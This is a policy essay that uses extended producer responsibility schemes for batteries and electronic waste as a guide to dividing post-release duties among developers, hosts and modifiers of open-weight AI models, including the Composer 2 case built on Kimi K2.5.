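# Extended producer responsibility as a guide to developers' duties for released AI models

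## What are producer responsibility and open-weight release?

Extended producer responsibility (EPR) is a policy that makes companies responsible for their products after customers have finished with them. Governments use it mostly for waste. A firm that sells televisions or tyres in a country with such a scheme has to pay for collecting and treating them once people throw them away, and sometimes has to organise the work itself. In an open-weight release, an AI developer publishes a trained model's parameters so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. In both cases, a producer hands over something it designed and loses most of its control over it, and other people live with the consequences. Waste law has more than thirty years of experience in dividing up duties in that situation, while AI law has only a few.

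The comparison has limits. Waste is physical, so officials can count and weigh it, and it is certain to arise because every television eventually breaks. Copies of a model cost almost nothing to make, nobody can count them once they circulate, and most never hurt anyone. Harm from a model depends on what someone does with it. Given these differences, how much of the way duties are divided for waste also applies to models? When a stranger modifies a released model or uses it to do damage, which duties should stay with the organisation that trained it, which should pass to others, and which should they share?

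### Where producer responsibility came from

By the late 1980s, towns in rich countries had more waste than they could manage, the waste was a more complicated mix, and residents were fighting new landfills and incinerators. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) traces extended producer responsibility (EPR) to these problems in its guide for governments, *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2016). The policy moved the cost of disposal from municipalities and taxpayers to producers. Governments hoped producers would then design products that were cheaper to dispose of.

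The idea of producer responsibility is older than the term. Thomas Lindhqvist's *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (2000) finds it in a Swedish government bill of 1975, which said that manufacturers should know how to deal with a discarded product before they begin making it. For years hardly any regulation required this. A West German government report on the country's 1986 Waste Law likewise argued that "all products sooner or later will become waste", so producers should work out how to dispose of them at the planning stage. Lindhqvist, a researcher at Lund University, formally introduced the concept in a 1990 report to the Swedish environment ministry, written with Karl Lidgren, and defined it in a follow-up report in 1992. Germany adopted a packaging ordinance in 1991. By 2016 the OECD counted about 400 schemes, and more than 70% of those it reviewed had been set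 up since 2001.

Officials who ran waste plants repeatedly pointed out that they had no say in the design of the products they received. Producers did, and Lindhqvist concluded that their knowledge and their opportunity to change the product gave them a special responsibility. This argument rests on control over design and does not require fault. For example, a battery maker may have broken no law and still be the only party who can make the next battery less toxic.

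The OECD web page *Extended producer responsibility* defines EPR as a policy that extends a producer's responsibility for a product to "the post-consumer stage" of its life. Most governments start from this definition. An EPR policy shifts some or all of the physical or economic responsibility upstream from municipalities to the producer, and it gives producers a reason to consider the environment when they design products.

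EPR is related to the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD first set out internationally in a 1972 recommendation. The principle holds that whoever causes pollution should bear the cost of controlling it. EPR does not fit the principle perfectly, because it is not clear who the polluter is when a householder drops a battery in the wrong bin. EPR charges the producer, who raises the price, so consumers ultimately pay. Lindhqvist saw this as the purpose of EPR, because otherwise the price leaves out the cost of disposal, so the buyer overlooks it and the designer may too. According to the OECD, EPR alone does not aim to charge producers the full environmental cost of their products, since pricing so many kinds of waste would be impractical. Applying EPR to AI would therefore provide a way to pay for collection and treatment, but making producers pay for all the damage would require another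 mechanism.

### The kinds of responsibility

In the early 1990s, Lindhqvist distinguished four types of producer responsibility: liability, economic, physical and informative, with continued ownership as a further possibility. The AI equivalents below are loose, and Lindhqvist did not propose them.

| Kind | For a product that becomes waste | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The producer answers for proven environmental damage from the product | The developer compensates people whom the model harms |
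| Economic | The producer pays some or all of the cost of collection, recycling or disposal | The developer pays into a fund for monitoring or defence against misuse |
| Physical | The producer helps to handle the used product or its effects | The developer fixes faults, watches for misuse or withdraws the model |
| Ownership | The producer goes on owning the product throughout its life | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access |
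| Informative | The producer supplies information on the product's environmental properties | The developer publishes test results and known dangers |

In practice, EPR relies mainly on the economic and physical kinds of responsibility. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024) distinguishes financial EPR, in which the public sector runs the collection and recovers its costs from producers, from operational EPR, in which producers organize and pay for the collection themselves. Neither form makes a producer compensate a victim, so EPR offers the least guidance on questions of liability, such as whether a developer should pay for a fraud that someone committed with its model. The schemes are closer to questions about who should fund monitoring and who should tell the next firm in the chain what the tests found.

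Ownership deserves more attention than it gets in waste policy. Lindhqvist expected manufacturers with full physical and economic responsibility to move gradually towards selling a product's function while keeping ownership of the product. AI developers can do this immediately by hosting a model without releasing its weights.

### One model from training to use

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during training. According to *Open Source AI*, a forum post on regulation, training is the most expensive part of making a model, and anyone who has the weights can skip it. Developers can publish the weights without publishing everything else. Meta, for example, released the weights of its Llama 2 model without the training code or the original data. Such a release is called "open-weight" because "open-source" would imply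 that more had been published.

Several companies can handle a model before it reaches users, as happened with Composer 2, a coding model that appeared in March 2026. The original developer was Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trained a model called Kimi K2.5 and released its weights. Fireworks AI was the inference provider, which means it hosted the model on its own servers and sold access to it. Developers also post weights on model hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, was the modifier, because it changed Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2.

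The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Cursor's training steps. Cursor first continued the model's basic training on a large body of data, mostly code. It used most of the computing on sequences of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then ran a shorter phase on sequences of up to 256,000 so that the model could take in more of a project at once. Next, it trained the model briefly on selected coding tasks. It finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. According to Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2*, these tasks included debugging, running commands and editing several files together. People in the field call most further training of this sort fine-tuning, and the result is a derivative of the original model. Cursor put the derivative into its editor, where programmers used it to write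 software.

Those programmers did not know where the model came from. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi, and the company confirmed the connection only after users had spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Moonshot then said that the arrangement was authorised and made through Fireworks. The commentary *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* attributes the omission more to the means of access than to the company, because a firm that uses a model through an inference provider never downloads it or sees the licence file that comes with it. In Lindhqvist's terms, informative responsibility failed even though every company in the chain was identifiable and on good terms with the others. A derivative model may carry no mark of its origin, whereas a television at a recycling depot usually has a brand name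 on the front.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. That split is a poor measure of responsibility, because a modifier can remove a model's safeguards with far less effort than it takes to teach the model to program well. Cursor later made another derivative, Composer 2.5, from the same open weights, fine-tuning it on 25 times as many artificial tasks as before, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

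The way a developer releases a model determines what the developer can do afterwards. With a hosted model, users send requests and receive answers while the host keeps the weights. The host can refuse a request, close an account, add a safeguard or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer releases the weights themselves. Nobody can recall them, and users can get round the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it or by "jailbreaking" it with cleverly written prompts, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. The two forms can also be combined. Cursor runs Composer 2 as part of its own product and could withdraw it, while Moonshot cannot withdraw Kimi K2.5. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) notes that it is harder to decide who is responsible when one model underlies many uses, and advises policymakers to look at how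 a system reaches the public before they allocate duties.

### Who should carry which duty

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats openness as a question of who controls AI, who benefits from it and who bears responsibility when it fails. Proposals for who should bear that responsibility range from one end of the AI supply chain to the other.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, is at one end of the debate with its model bill on product liability. It argues that only the developers of the most advanced models have real access to the design decisions, data, test results and controls, so they are best placed to prevent harm. Yet they use contracts to push liability onto firms that can do little to test the model or make it safe. The waste officials made the same complaint. The argument is convincing for design and training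 data, but less so for controls once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model then has their own controls and can remove the developer's.

Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, by contrast, would shift responsibility to the firms that build on a model. If developers sold or leased them the model itself, with its documentation, these firms could test it as much as they liked inside their own products, and could then "fully bear responsibility" for the outcome. That may work between companies with engineers and lawyers, but it assumes that the recipient wants a safe product, so it doesn't help with an anonymous person who downloads a model to strip out its safeguards.

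Most other proposals divide the duties, usually according to what each party controls. The essay *Responsibility follows control* makes model developers responsible for training and release, product builders for what the system may access and whether a person must approve its actions, and users for deliberate misuse. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* takes a similar view on behalf of the software industry, which has an interest in avoiding duties over things it cannot control. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that a firm that builds a system much more capable than the model inside it is best placed to take on at least some of the risk management.

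Beyond fairness, there is a practical reason to divide responsibility between a model's original developer and later firms, because placing it all on one side may create problems on the other. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifiers can make a model more capable or damage its safety features, and so defeat rules that bind only the original developer. An article in Fast Company Middle East compares rules that bind only the later firms to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of the suppliers, who may then take less care. The idea of sharing responsibility predates the current models. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) proposed "co-responsibility" between the producers of a model and the users who find new applications for it, since those applications lay outside the producers' control.

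Despite its name, EPR also divides duties among several parties. In an OECD example, each party has a job it can do: the producer pays and reports, the consumer brings the old product to a collection point, a shop or municipality provides that point, and a licensed waste company treats the waste.

It is harder to say what work a fee would pay for when the product is a released model. The OECD says that an EPR fee is not a tax, because it pays for a service. Waste schemes also have trouble setting the fee, and Lindhqvist acknowledged that future costs are often unknown, especially for complex products that last for years. But a car will eventually be scrapped and someone will be paid to dismantle it, whereas no one can offer to collect the copies of a model. A fee on release could pay for monitoring, defences against misuse or compensation, and each would be a different policy carried out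 by different people.

Debate about widening EPR has mostly concerned physical goods. The OECD's *New Aspects of EPR* considers further product groups, such as fishing gear and textiles, and further kinds of impact. In AI policy, the closer parallel is a tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the harms of AI, including severe misuse, as externalities, meaning costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. AI firms may gain from what causes the harm, as when they release a powerful model that others can use maliciously. A tax could put a price on that harm without requiring anyone to take anything back, but it would not settle who repairs the damage.

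## Which duties do producers carry after a sale?

EPR laws determine who does the work after a sale and who pays for it. A detailed example is Chapter VIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (2023), usually called the Batteries Regulation. The chapter has applied since 18 August 2025 and covers every kind of battery, from button cells to electric car batteries. Most of the details below concern portable batteries, which are sealed, weigh no more than 5 kg and are not made for industry or vehicles.

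### Before the first sale

A firm's duties begin when it makes a battery available for the first time in a member state. "Making available" means supplying a battery for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. A firm that gives batteries away as samples therefore has the same duties as one that sells them. The inclusion of free products matters for AI because developers usually publish open weights free of charge. A company that does so to attract customers to its paid services would probably meet a similarly worded test, but a student who uploads a model as a hobby probably would not.

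The test applies country by country. If a German manufacturer sells batteries at home and a Danish wholesaler brings some of them to Denmark, the manufacturer is the producer in Germany and the wholesaler is the producer in Denmark. Batteries inside other products count too, so a firm that imports electric toothbrushes is a battery producer. A supermarket that sells batteries under its own brand is also a producer if the maker's name does not appear on them, as is a firm that puts remanufactured batteries on the market.

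Making importers responsible fits awkwardly with Lindhqvist's argument that producers should be responsible because they control the design. An importer of electric toothbrushes can choose its suppliers but does not control the battery chemistry. Legislators presumably accepted the mismatch because national authorities need a firm they can reach. A similar rule for AI would give the duties to the first company to offer a model commercially in a country, which might only host a model that someone else trained.

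Before supplying any batteries, the producer has to join a national register in each country where it is the first supplier. It gives its contact details, tax number, brand names, and the type and chemistry of its batteries, and explains how it will meet its duties. The authority has up to 12 weeks to issue a registration number once it has all the information. Shops and other distributors have to check the register before they sell a producer's batteries, so an unregistered producer should have trouble finding sellers.

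The next step is authorisation, for which the applicant must show that its arrangements can handle the quantity of batteries involved and meet the collection target. It must also provide a financial guarantee. Once authorised, it must review its performance at least every three years, and the authority can revoke the authorisation if collection falls short. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a regulator's approval of its plan for dealing with problems after release. That is more demanding than publishing a safety policy, because the regulator could reject the plan. But the regulator would need a standard for judging the plan, as battery authorities have in their numerical collection target.

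Few producers do all this alone. They can appoint a producer responsibility organisation (PRO), which applies for the authorisation and runs the collection for its members, and a government can require them to appoint one for a particular category of battery. *Extended producer responsibility: Design, functioning and effects* (Dimitropoulos, Tijm and in 't Veld, 2021), a study for two Dutch government research institutes, found that individual schemes have mainly appeared in concentrated markets where producers benefit from running their own take-back system. A PRO spreads the costs over many firms and makes free riding harder, but its members still carry the financial responsibility.

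A handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and each could afford its own arrangements for meeting duities like these. Many small firms and individuals publish derivative models, and a shared body would be their only realistic way to carry out such duties.

Some of the EU rules may soon change. *Extended producer responsibility: 2026 turning point* (Siefridt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes proposals to suspend until 2035 some duties to appoint representatives in other member states. The Parliament has also voted to change the EPR rules for small businesses, as Dennis reported in *MEPs back simplified EPR rules for small businesses* (2026). A leaked draft of the EU's Circular Economy Act contains more new rules, according to *Leaked EU plans set out EPR reforms and scrap export controls*.

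### What the fees pay for

Under Article 56(4) of the Batteries Regulation, producers' payments have to cover four kinds of cost:

- collecting waste batteries separately, transporting them and treating them, minus any income from reusing batteries or selling the recovered materials;
- surveying household rubbish to find out how many batteries people still throw into it;
- informing the public about preventing and managing battery waste;
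- gathering data and reporting it to the authorities.

These costs have to appear separately at the point of sale.

The word "separately" in the first item limits what producers pay for. They pay for a battery that arrives at a collection point, but the municipality pays for one that someone puts in the ordinary bin or drops in a park. Dimitropoulos and colleagues point out that this gives producers little reason to collect more than the target, because every extra battery costs them money. They suggest making producers also pay for the batteries that the system misses.

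The survey partly does this. Member states must carry it out every five years, and authorities can use the results to make producers add collection points or run information campaigns. Producers pay to find out how many batteries they missed, but not to deal with them. This part of the scheme would be fairly easy to copy for AI. Developers could fund independent research into how people misuse released models, and a regulator could use the findings to decide what to require of developers.

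Charging producers could also protect competition. Siefridt explains that when the public pays for waste, producers may receive an indirect subsidy that distorts competition. AI developers could receive a similar subsidy if taxpayers fund defences against misuse of released models. Its size would be hard to estimate, though, because many of those defences would be necessary anyway. Banks, for example, already had to guard against fraud before language models could be downloaded.

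### Collecting other firms' batteries

Producers of portable batteries must set up a collection system that covers the whole country, including areas where collection loses money. They provide free containers to shops, public authorities and other organisations that agree to act as collection points. They empty the containers regularly and send the batteries to a licensed facility. Anyone can drop off a battery for free, even if they don't buy a new one and didn't buy the old one from those producers.

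The duty covers all waste portable batteries "regardless of their nature, chemical composition, condition, brand or origin". A producer may therefore have to collect batteries sold by a competitor, or by a firm that went bankrupt years ago. Producers share responsibility for the whole waste stream, so nobody has to trace each battery to the company that sold it and bill that company.

The collection targets work the same way. Producers, or their PRO, must collect 45% of portable batteries by the end of 2023, 63% by the end of 2027 and 73% by the end of 2030. The first date had passed before the chapter took effect, so 45% is the current minimum. Batteries for electric bicycles and scooters have lower targets, starting at 51% by the end of 2028. Electric car batteries have no percentage target, but producers must still take them back free of charge.

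The rate is the weight of batteries collected in one year divided by the average weight sold per year over the previous three. If *C* stands for collection and *S* for sales, the rate in year 4 is:

3 × *C*₄ ÷ (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃)

Suppose producers sell 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tonnes in three successive years. Average sales are 1,000 tonnes, so they have to collect 630 tonnes in the fourth year to reach 63%.

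This is only an approximation, because many discarded batteries are more than three years old. If batteries last eight years and producers sold 500 tonnes eight years ago, they could collect every worn-out battery today and still have a collection rate of only 50%. In a shrinking market, the rate can exceed 100%. Dimitropoulos and colleagues encountered this kind of problem in a case study of batteries, and the European Commission has until August 2027 to adopt a better method.

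National authorities check progress at least once a year. If a producer or PRO is not doing enough to reach the target, it has three months to submit a draft corrective plan. A firm that keeps falling short can lose its authorisation and eventually its registration, without which it cannot legally sell.

The target makes producers responsible for what consumers as a whole do with used batteries, but not for one person throwing a battery into a river. Producers must make returning batteries easy enough that most people do it. AI developers are in a similar position because they cannot control what any particular user does but can affect how easy misuse is. A shared duty would also avoid having to trace where a model came from, which in the case of Composer 2 depended on users who happened to notice references to Kimi.

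Dividing costs among battery producers by sales works partly because a tonne of one firm's batteries costs about as much to handle as a tonne of another's with the same chemistry. But a few models could account for most of the serious misuse of AI, in which case fees based on downloads would make careful developers pay for careless ones. A target for reducing misuse would be harder still, because it would require an estimate of undetected misuse, whereas the battery formula requires only two weights.

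### What shops, users and recyclers have to do

Producers depend on others to collect the batteries. Shops must take back used batteries of the kinds they sell, whatever the brand and even if the customer buys nothing. For portable batteries, they need only accept as many as a household would normally discard. Shops pass the batteries on to the producers, a PRO or an approved waste company.

Users must keep batteries out of their ordinary rubbish and take them to a collection point. Scrapyards and electronics recyclers must hand over the batteries they remove from old cars and appliances, and keep records of doing so. Municipalities may run their own collection points, but they must then hand the batteries over for treatment or, where national rules allow, treat them themselves.

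Battery treatment plants have to accept all batteries brought to them, and nobody may landfill collected batteries or burn them for energy. The duty to recover materials falls on recyclers, who have to recover, for example, 50% of the lithium by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2031. The European Commission considers the current recycling targets adequate, according to Residuos Profesional's *La Comisión Europea mantiene los objetivos de reciclaje de baterías* (2026).

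Producers have to tell users where to return batteries and how to handle them safely. If a treatment company asks, they also have to explain free of charge how to remove a battery from a product and where its hazardous substances are, even if the company has never bought anything from them. By contrast, the licence file for Kimi K2.5 reached only those who downloaded the weights. A rule like the one for batteries could entitle any firm working with a derivative to ask the original developer what its safety tests had found.

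The users' duty is harder to apply to AI models. People who throw batteries in the wrong bin are mostly careless or in a hurry, so a container near the supermarket door can change their behavior. Someone who downloads a model to commit fraud is misusing it deliberately, so convenience or a publicity campaign will make little difference.

### Take-back, advance fees and deposits

The battery rules are an example of a take-back requirement, in which the government sets a target and producers organise the work of meeting it. Take-back requirements account for nearly three-quarters of the EPR schemes in the OECD's survey, and advance fees and deposits account for most of the rest. Each type gives producers a different duty, and governments and PROs can combine all three.

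A take-back requirement obliges the producer to set up collection points and arrange treatment, usually with a percentage target. The producer can choose how to persuade people to return the product, but customers are not paid for returning it.

With an advance fee, the customer pays for disposal when buying the product, and the producer or PRO uses the money for collection and treatment. This avoids a charge at the end, which people might dump the product to escape. It also provides money to dispose of long-lived products, such as cars, even if their maker has closed. But the fee gives customers no reason to return the product once they have paid. In the Netherlands, the PRO for batteries charges an advance fee to finance the take-back system.

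Under a deposit-refund system, the customer pays a deposit at purchase and gets it back on returning the product. The producer must handle the payments and provide a place for returns, and unclaimed deposits help cover the cost. People also have a reason to pick up litter, because anyone who finds a bottle can claim the refund. *A Survey of the Recent EPR Economic Literature*, by Kaffine and O’Reilly, concludes that a combined instrument such as deposit and refund is likely to be more efficient than an advance fee alone. Yet few places add other mandatory EPR measures to a deposit system in the same sector, according to *Deposit-refund systems and the interplay with additional mandatory extended producer responsibility policies*, by Laubinger, Brown and colleagues. The Commission must report by the end of 2027 on whether deposits would work for batteries.

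An advance fee would be the simplest of these to apply to AI, because a developer can pay it on release and nobody has to return anything. A take-back requirement would have to become a different duty, such as investigating reports of misuse within a fixed time. Deposits would not work, because someone who returns a model, unlike someone who returns a bottle, can keep a copy.

### Where these duties stop

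Suppose the battery of an electric bicycle catches fire in a hallway and injures someone. The injured person would seek compensation under product liability law, because Chapter VIII of the Batteries Regulation covers the collection and treatment of the burnt-out battery, not the injury. Other parts of the Regulation address the danger to people who own the same model of battery. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its battery breaks the safety rules must correct the fault, withdraw the battery from sale or recall it. Authorities can also order a recall of a battery that meets all the rules but is still dangerous.

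Most of the harm that people fear from released models happens while someone is using the model, as when a battery catches fire. Unlike a battery, a model never wears out and becomes waste. Battery producers' duties are therefore a guide to developers' work after release, such as monitoring and reporting, but not to compensation.

The table lists the main duties for batteries, each with the closest action an AI developer could take. Where a duty belongs to someone other than the producer, the last column shows how the developer could help that party's counterpart in AI.

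| Duty under the battery rules | Who holds it | Nearest act for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Register before supplying the product | Producer | Give a regulator the model's name and a contact before release |
| Obtain authorisation | Producer or PRO | Submit a plan for handling problems after release |
| Pay for collection, treatment, surveys, information and reporting | Producer, usually through a PRO | Pay into a fund for monitoring and research into misuse |
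| Take back used products of any brand free of charge | Producer or PRO | Help investigate misuse of any released model; nobody can collect the copies |
| Reach a collection target | Producer or PRO | Meet a deadline for responding to reports; a target for total misuse has no reliable measure |
| Give users and treatment companies safety information | Producer or PRO for users; producer for treatment companies | Publish test results and known dangers, and answer modifiers' questions |
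| Report quantities every year | Producer or PRO | Report known downloads and incidents |
| Accept used products in shops | Distributor | Give model hubs a contact to whom they can forward complaints |
| Discard batteries separately | User | Give users a simple way to report faults and misuse |
| Hand over batteries found in old cars and appliances | Vehicle and electronics treatment facilities | Accept reports from firms that find faults in products built on the model |
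| Recycle to a set standard | Recycler | Help outside specialists to develop and test fixes |

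## How well have producer responsibility schemes worked?

Countries with EPR schemes generally collect and recycle more waste than before, and producers now pay for much of the work that municipalities used to fund. The schemes have done much less for reuse, and nobody has shown that they make waste management cheaper overall. It is also hard to tell how much of the extra recycling would have happened without the schemes.

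### Electronic waste in the EU

In 2002, the EU adopted a directive that makes producers finance the collection and treatment of discarded electrical and electronic equipment, from fridges to phones. It revised the directive in 2012. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) reviews how the revised version worked in all 27 member states from August 2012 to the end of 2023.

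The Commission combined a supporting study by outside contractors with statistics, published research and the views of interested parties. This is a reasonable way to check whether countries met their targets, which requires only reported weights, but a weaker way to find out what the directive caused. Every member state had to apply the directive, so the Commission had no EU country without it for comparison. The Commission also lacked good data on costs and on harm to health and the environment.

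The schemes collected about 65% more electronic waste by weight in 2021 than in 2012. Member states can choose a collection target of either 65% of recent sales, calculated with the same formula as for batteries, or 85% of the waste generated that year. Even with this choice, 24 of them missed their target, and the Commission opened infringement proceedings against them in July 2024.

The schemes failed to collect 46% of the EU's electronic waste separately. EuRIC's *WEEE Directive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the full evaluation by a recyclers' association, gives the destinations of this 46%, as shares of all electronic waste:

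- 14% ends up in metal scrap;
- 8% goes into ordinary rubbish bins, though this share is falling;
- 5% goes abroad illegally;
- 5% goes abroad for reuse;
- 14% has no known destination.

Some of this waste bypasses the producers' system because it is valuable to someone else. More collection points will not bring back a washing machine that a scrap dealer has taken for its steel. Officials cannot account for the last 14%, even though it consists of physical objects whose sale producers had to report. Copies of an open-weight model would be far harder to track.

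The Commission concluded that the directive had not been effective enough at collection, but credited it with safer waste treatment, lower carbon emissions and better cooperation among the firms and authorities involved.

### When sales grow faster than collection

The collection rate has fallen recently even though the weight collected has grown. According to Eurostat's *Waste statistics* (2025), collection rose by 75% between 2012 and 2023, from 3.0 million to 5.2 million tonnes, while sales of new equipment rose by 89%. The collection rate was 40.6% of recent sales in 2022, according to the European Environment Agency, and 37.5% in 2023, according to Eurostat. Only Bulgaria, Latvia and Slovakia reached the 65% target in 2023, and only Poland reached the 85% target.

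France reached 44.2%. Its environment agency, ADEME, examined practice in eight countries to find out how France could do better. The resulting study, *Improving the levers encouraging collection of waste electrical and electronic equipment* (Laurent-Dewaele, Deprouw and colleagues, 2025), proposes 24 actions, 11 of them priorities.

Part of the problem is that the collection target for waste electrical and electronic equipment (WEEE) is based on recent sales. Sales of solar panels and their converters grew by 23% a year between 2013 and 2022. A panel sold in 2022 raises the weight that a country has to collect over the next three years, but it will probably stay on the roof for decades. The WEEE Forum's *Towards more meaningful and robust WEEE management targets* (2025) calls the target "not fit for purpose" for this reason. The Forum represents PROs, which would benefit from an easier target,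 but the flaw is real, and the battery target has it too.

Rising sales also make it harder to judge the 65% increase in collection. EuRIC's figures suggest that growth in waste explains less than a third of the increase, although EuRIC itself attributes it mainly to higher sales. Electronic waste grew by 20% between 2012 and 2021, from 7 million to 8.4 million tonnes, so collection would also have grown by 20% if the schemes had kept collecting the same share. The rest of the increase came from collecting, or at least recording, a larger share.

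Better recording may account for some of that. The WEEE Forum points out that official figures leave out unreported collection, so a scrap dealer who starts reporting adds to the total without collecting any more equipment. The EU also extended the directive to more kinds of equipment in August 2018. Counts of AI incidents would be just as ambiguous. If reports of fraud involving released models doubled in a year, the models might be doing more damage, more people might be using them, or victims might have found out where to complain.

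### Rewarding what is easy to weigh

The recycling figures look much better than the collection figures. Member states report that they recycle or prepare for reuse between 80% and 84% of the electronic waste they collect. Preparing for reuse means checking, cleaning or repairing a discarded product so that someone can use it again, and it contributed only about 2% towards the targets. The European Commission found that recycling had grown because collection had grown, and that the directive itself had done little to improve recycling.

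The directive sets a combined target for recycling and reuse, so a scheme gets the same credit for shredding a working laptop as for finding it a new owner. Dimitropoulos and colleagues suggest separate targets for reuse. Few schemes have tried this, though the French furniture scheme called for a 50% increase in reuse by 2017. In August 2026, the EEB, a network of environmental campaign groups, complained in *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E-Waste* that most electronic waste schemes still concentrate on paying for collection and recycling.

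Another weakness of the recycling target is that it counts the weight that enters a recycling plant rather than the weight recycled. According to EuRIC, plants effectively recycle only 50–60% of what they take in, and the rest is burned. They recover up to 95% of some metals but send 45% of the plastics straight to energy-producing incinerators. Precious metals make up about 0.01% of the weight, so a plant could lose all of them without visibly changing its recycling rate.

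Higher treatment standards would help, but only about 23% of recycling facilities apply them, and only six member states have made treatment standards compulsory. These standards involve sorting, dismantling and testing, which cost money, and the official rate barely reflects how well a plant does this work.

Weight can also be a misleading measure of collection. In 14 countries that the WEEE Forum studied, the weight of screens collected fell by 3.9% a year between 2013 and 2022, probably because people had fewer heavy old televisions left to throw out and more thin ones. The number of screens collected may have risen over the same period.

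AI regulators could easily make similar mistakes. If they counted the safety tests a developer ran after release, the developer could run many easy ones. If they counted the misuse reports a developer closed, its staff would have a reason to close them quickly. If they concentrated on the most downloaded models, they could miss a rarely downloaded derivative made specifically for fraud, much as the recycling target misses the gold.

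### Who pays, and whether anyone saves money

In a 2021 review, Dimitropoulos and colleagues used published research and interviews with people involved in the schemes to compare EPR with a system in which local authorities deal with the waste. They concluded that EPR increases separate collection because producers provide return points and information. They also found that EPR had moved costs from municipalities to producers and consumers.

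The literature review could not establish whether the total cost had gone up or down, and identified this as one of the most important gaps in the research. Producer responsibility organisations might save money through their scale, but they consider their detailed costs commercially sensitive and are generally unwilling to share them. The studies reviewed lacked this data too, so the review could not fill the gap.

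A producer responsibility scheme can save towns money without reducing the total cost of handling waste. Suppose a town saves €1 million a year when a scheme takes over its electronic waste, and producers spend €1.2 million on the same job. The country has spent an extra €200,000, which is worthwhile only if better treatment brings at least that much benefit. Smith (2005), in *Analytical Framework for Evaluating Costs and Benefits of EPR Programmes*, written for the OECD, sets out what to compare. Costs include collection and the time households spend sorting their rubbish. Benefits include less pollution from landfills, incinerators and the extraction of raw materials. Smith found few systematic evaluations of this kind and warned that some costs and benefits would always be impossible to quantify precisely.

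Twenty years later, the European Commission still had too little data to do the calculation for electronic waste. Producers are supposed to cover the cost of collection, but their fees do not fully cover what municipalities spend. Costs per tonne vary with the type of equipment, local infrastructure and population density. The Commission estimates that each producer responsibility organisation spends about €2,449 a year on collection, treatment and logistics, which cannot be right for organisations that handle thousands of tonnes. Its figures are most precise for paperwork, where standard forms for registration and reporting save producers about €11.2 million a year.

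A fund that AI developers paid into could become just as hard to evaluate if its managers kept their spending secret. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the managers from the start to publish what they spend on each task. Otherwise, the public might learn how much developers had paid but not whether a government agency could have done the same monitoring for less.

### Did the schemes cause the improvement?

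Recycling often rises sharply after a country adopts EPR. Germany's recycling rate for packaging and printed paper rose from 38% to 76% after it introduced its scheme in 1991, according to Waste Dive's report on a 2025 literature review by the Environmental Research & Education Foundation, an American research charity. The Recycling Partnership (2023), a non-profit that promotes recycling, examined seven packaging schemes, including those in Quebec and South Korea, and found strong growth in recycling rates, which it took as proof that EPR works.

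Growth in recycling does not by itself prove that a scheme caused it. A government may raise its landfill tax at about the same time, which makes dumping more expensive and recycling more attractive. Higher scrap metal prices also make recycling more attractive. To separate these causes, a researcher needs data from similar places without a scheme, or at least from before the scheme began. The foundation found that such baseline data were often missing, that studies defined recycling rates differently, and that PROs disclosed too little. It still concluded that the schemes generally increase recycling, especially of awkward products such as mattresses and car batteries.

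Comparing places with and without EPR can mislead too. Kaffine and O'Reilly found that US states whose residents care more about the environment are more likely to adopt EPR. Those residents might have recycled more anyway. Local rules also matter. Dimitropoulos and colleagues report that Dutch municipalities that charge households for the amount of rubbish they throw away collect 39% more plastic, metal and drinks packaging per person than those that do not. Both groups are in a country with EPR for packaging, so EPR cannot explain the gap. The charges may not fully explain it either, because residents of the municipalities that charge may be keener recyclers.

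Kaffine and O'Reilly reviewed the economic research on EPR and found that most of it was theoretical and that too few studies controlled carefully for other causes. Ishimura later tried to do so in *Impact of recycling policies on plastic waste aimed at municipalities* (2021), using an unusual feature of Japanese law. Japan makes producers pay fees for recycling packaging, but each municipality decides whether to join the national system and for which materials.

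A municipality that joins sells its sorted plastic to recyclers the government has selected, so it does not have to find a buyer. It can also earn a payment, funded by the producers' fees, for the quantity and quality of what it supplies. Inspectors visit unannounced and grade the plastic from A to D.

Ishimura used records from all 1,718 Japanese municipalities for 2007 to 2018. Municipalities in the system recycled an average of 4.4 kg of plastic packaging per person a year, compared with 2.6 kg in the others. But the municipalities that joined may already have been different. Ishimura therefore looked at how recycling changed when a municipality joined or left, and allowed for nationwide changes in each year, such as a fall in the price of plastic. The estimated effect of joining was about 1.4 kg per person a year.

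That estimate could still be wrong if municipalities joined just when they expected to recycle more. Ishimura therefore predicted whether each municipality would join from the share of municipalities in its prefecture that had taken part the year before. The method assumes that this share influences a municipality's decision but has no other effect on how much plastic it recycles. It gives an increase of 3.1–3.9 kg per person for plastic packaging and 0.4–0.5 kg for plastic bottles. As a check, Ishimura looked at materials the law doesn't cover, such as metals and cloth, and found no significant change.

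This is good evidence that the system increased recycling, but the size of the effect is less certain. Ishimura expected the simpler method to exaggerate the effect, yet the correction more than doubled the estimate. The assumption about neighbours could also fail if, for example, a new recycling plant led the whole prefecture to join and also made recycling easier. Producers all over Japan were already subject to the law, so the study measures what municipalities gained by joining, not what would happen if Japan stopped charging producers.

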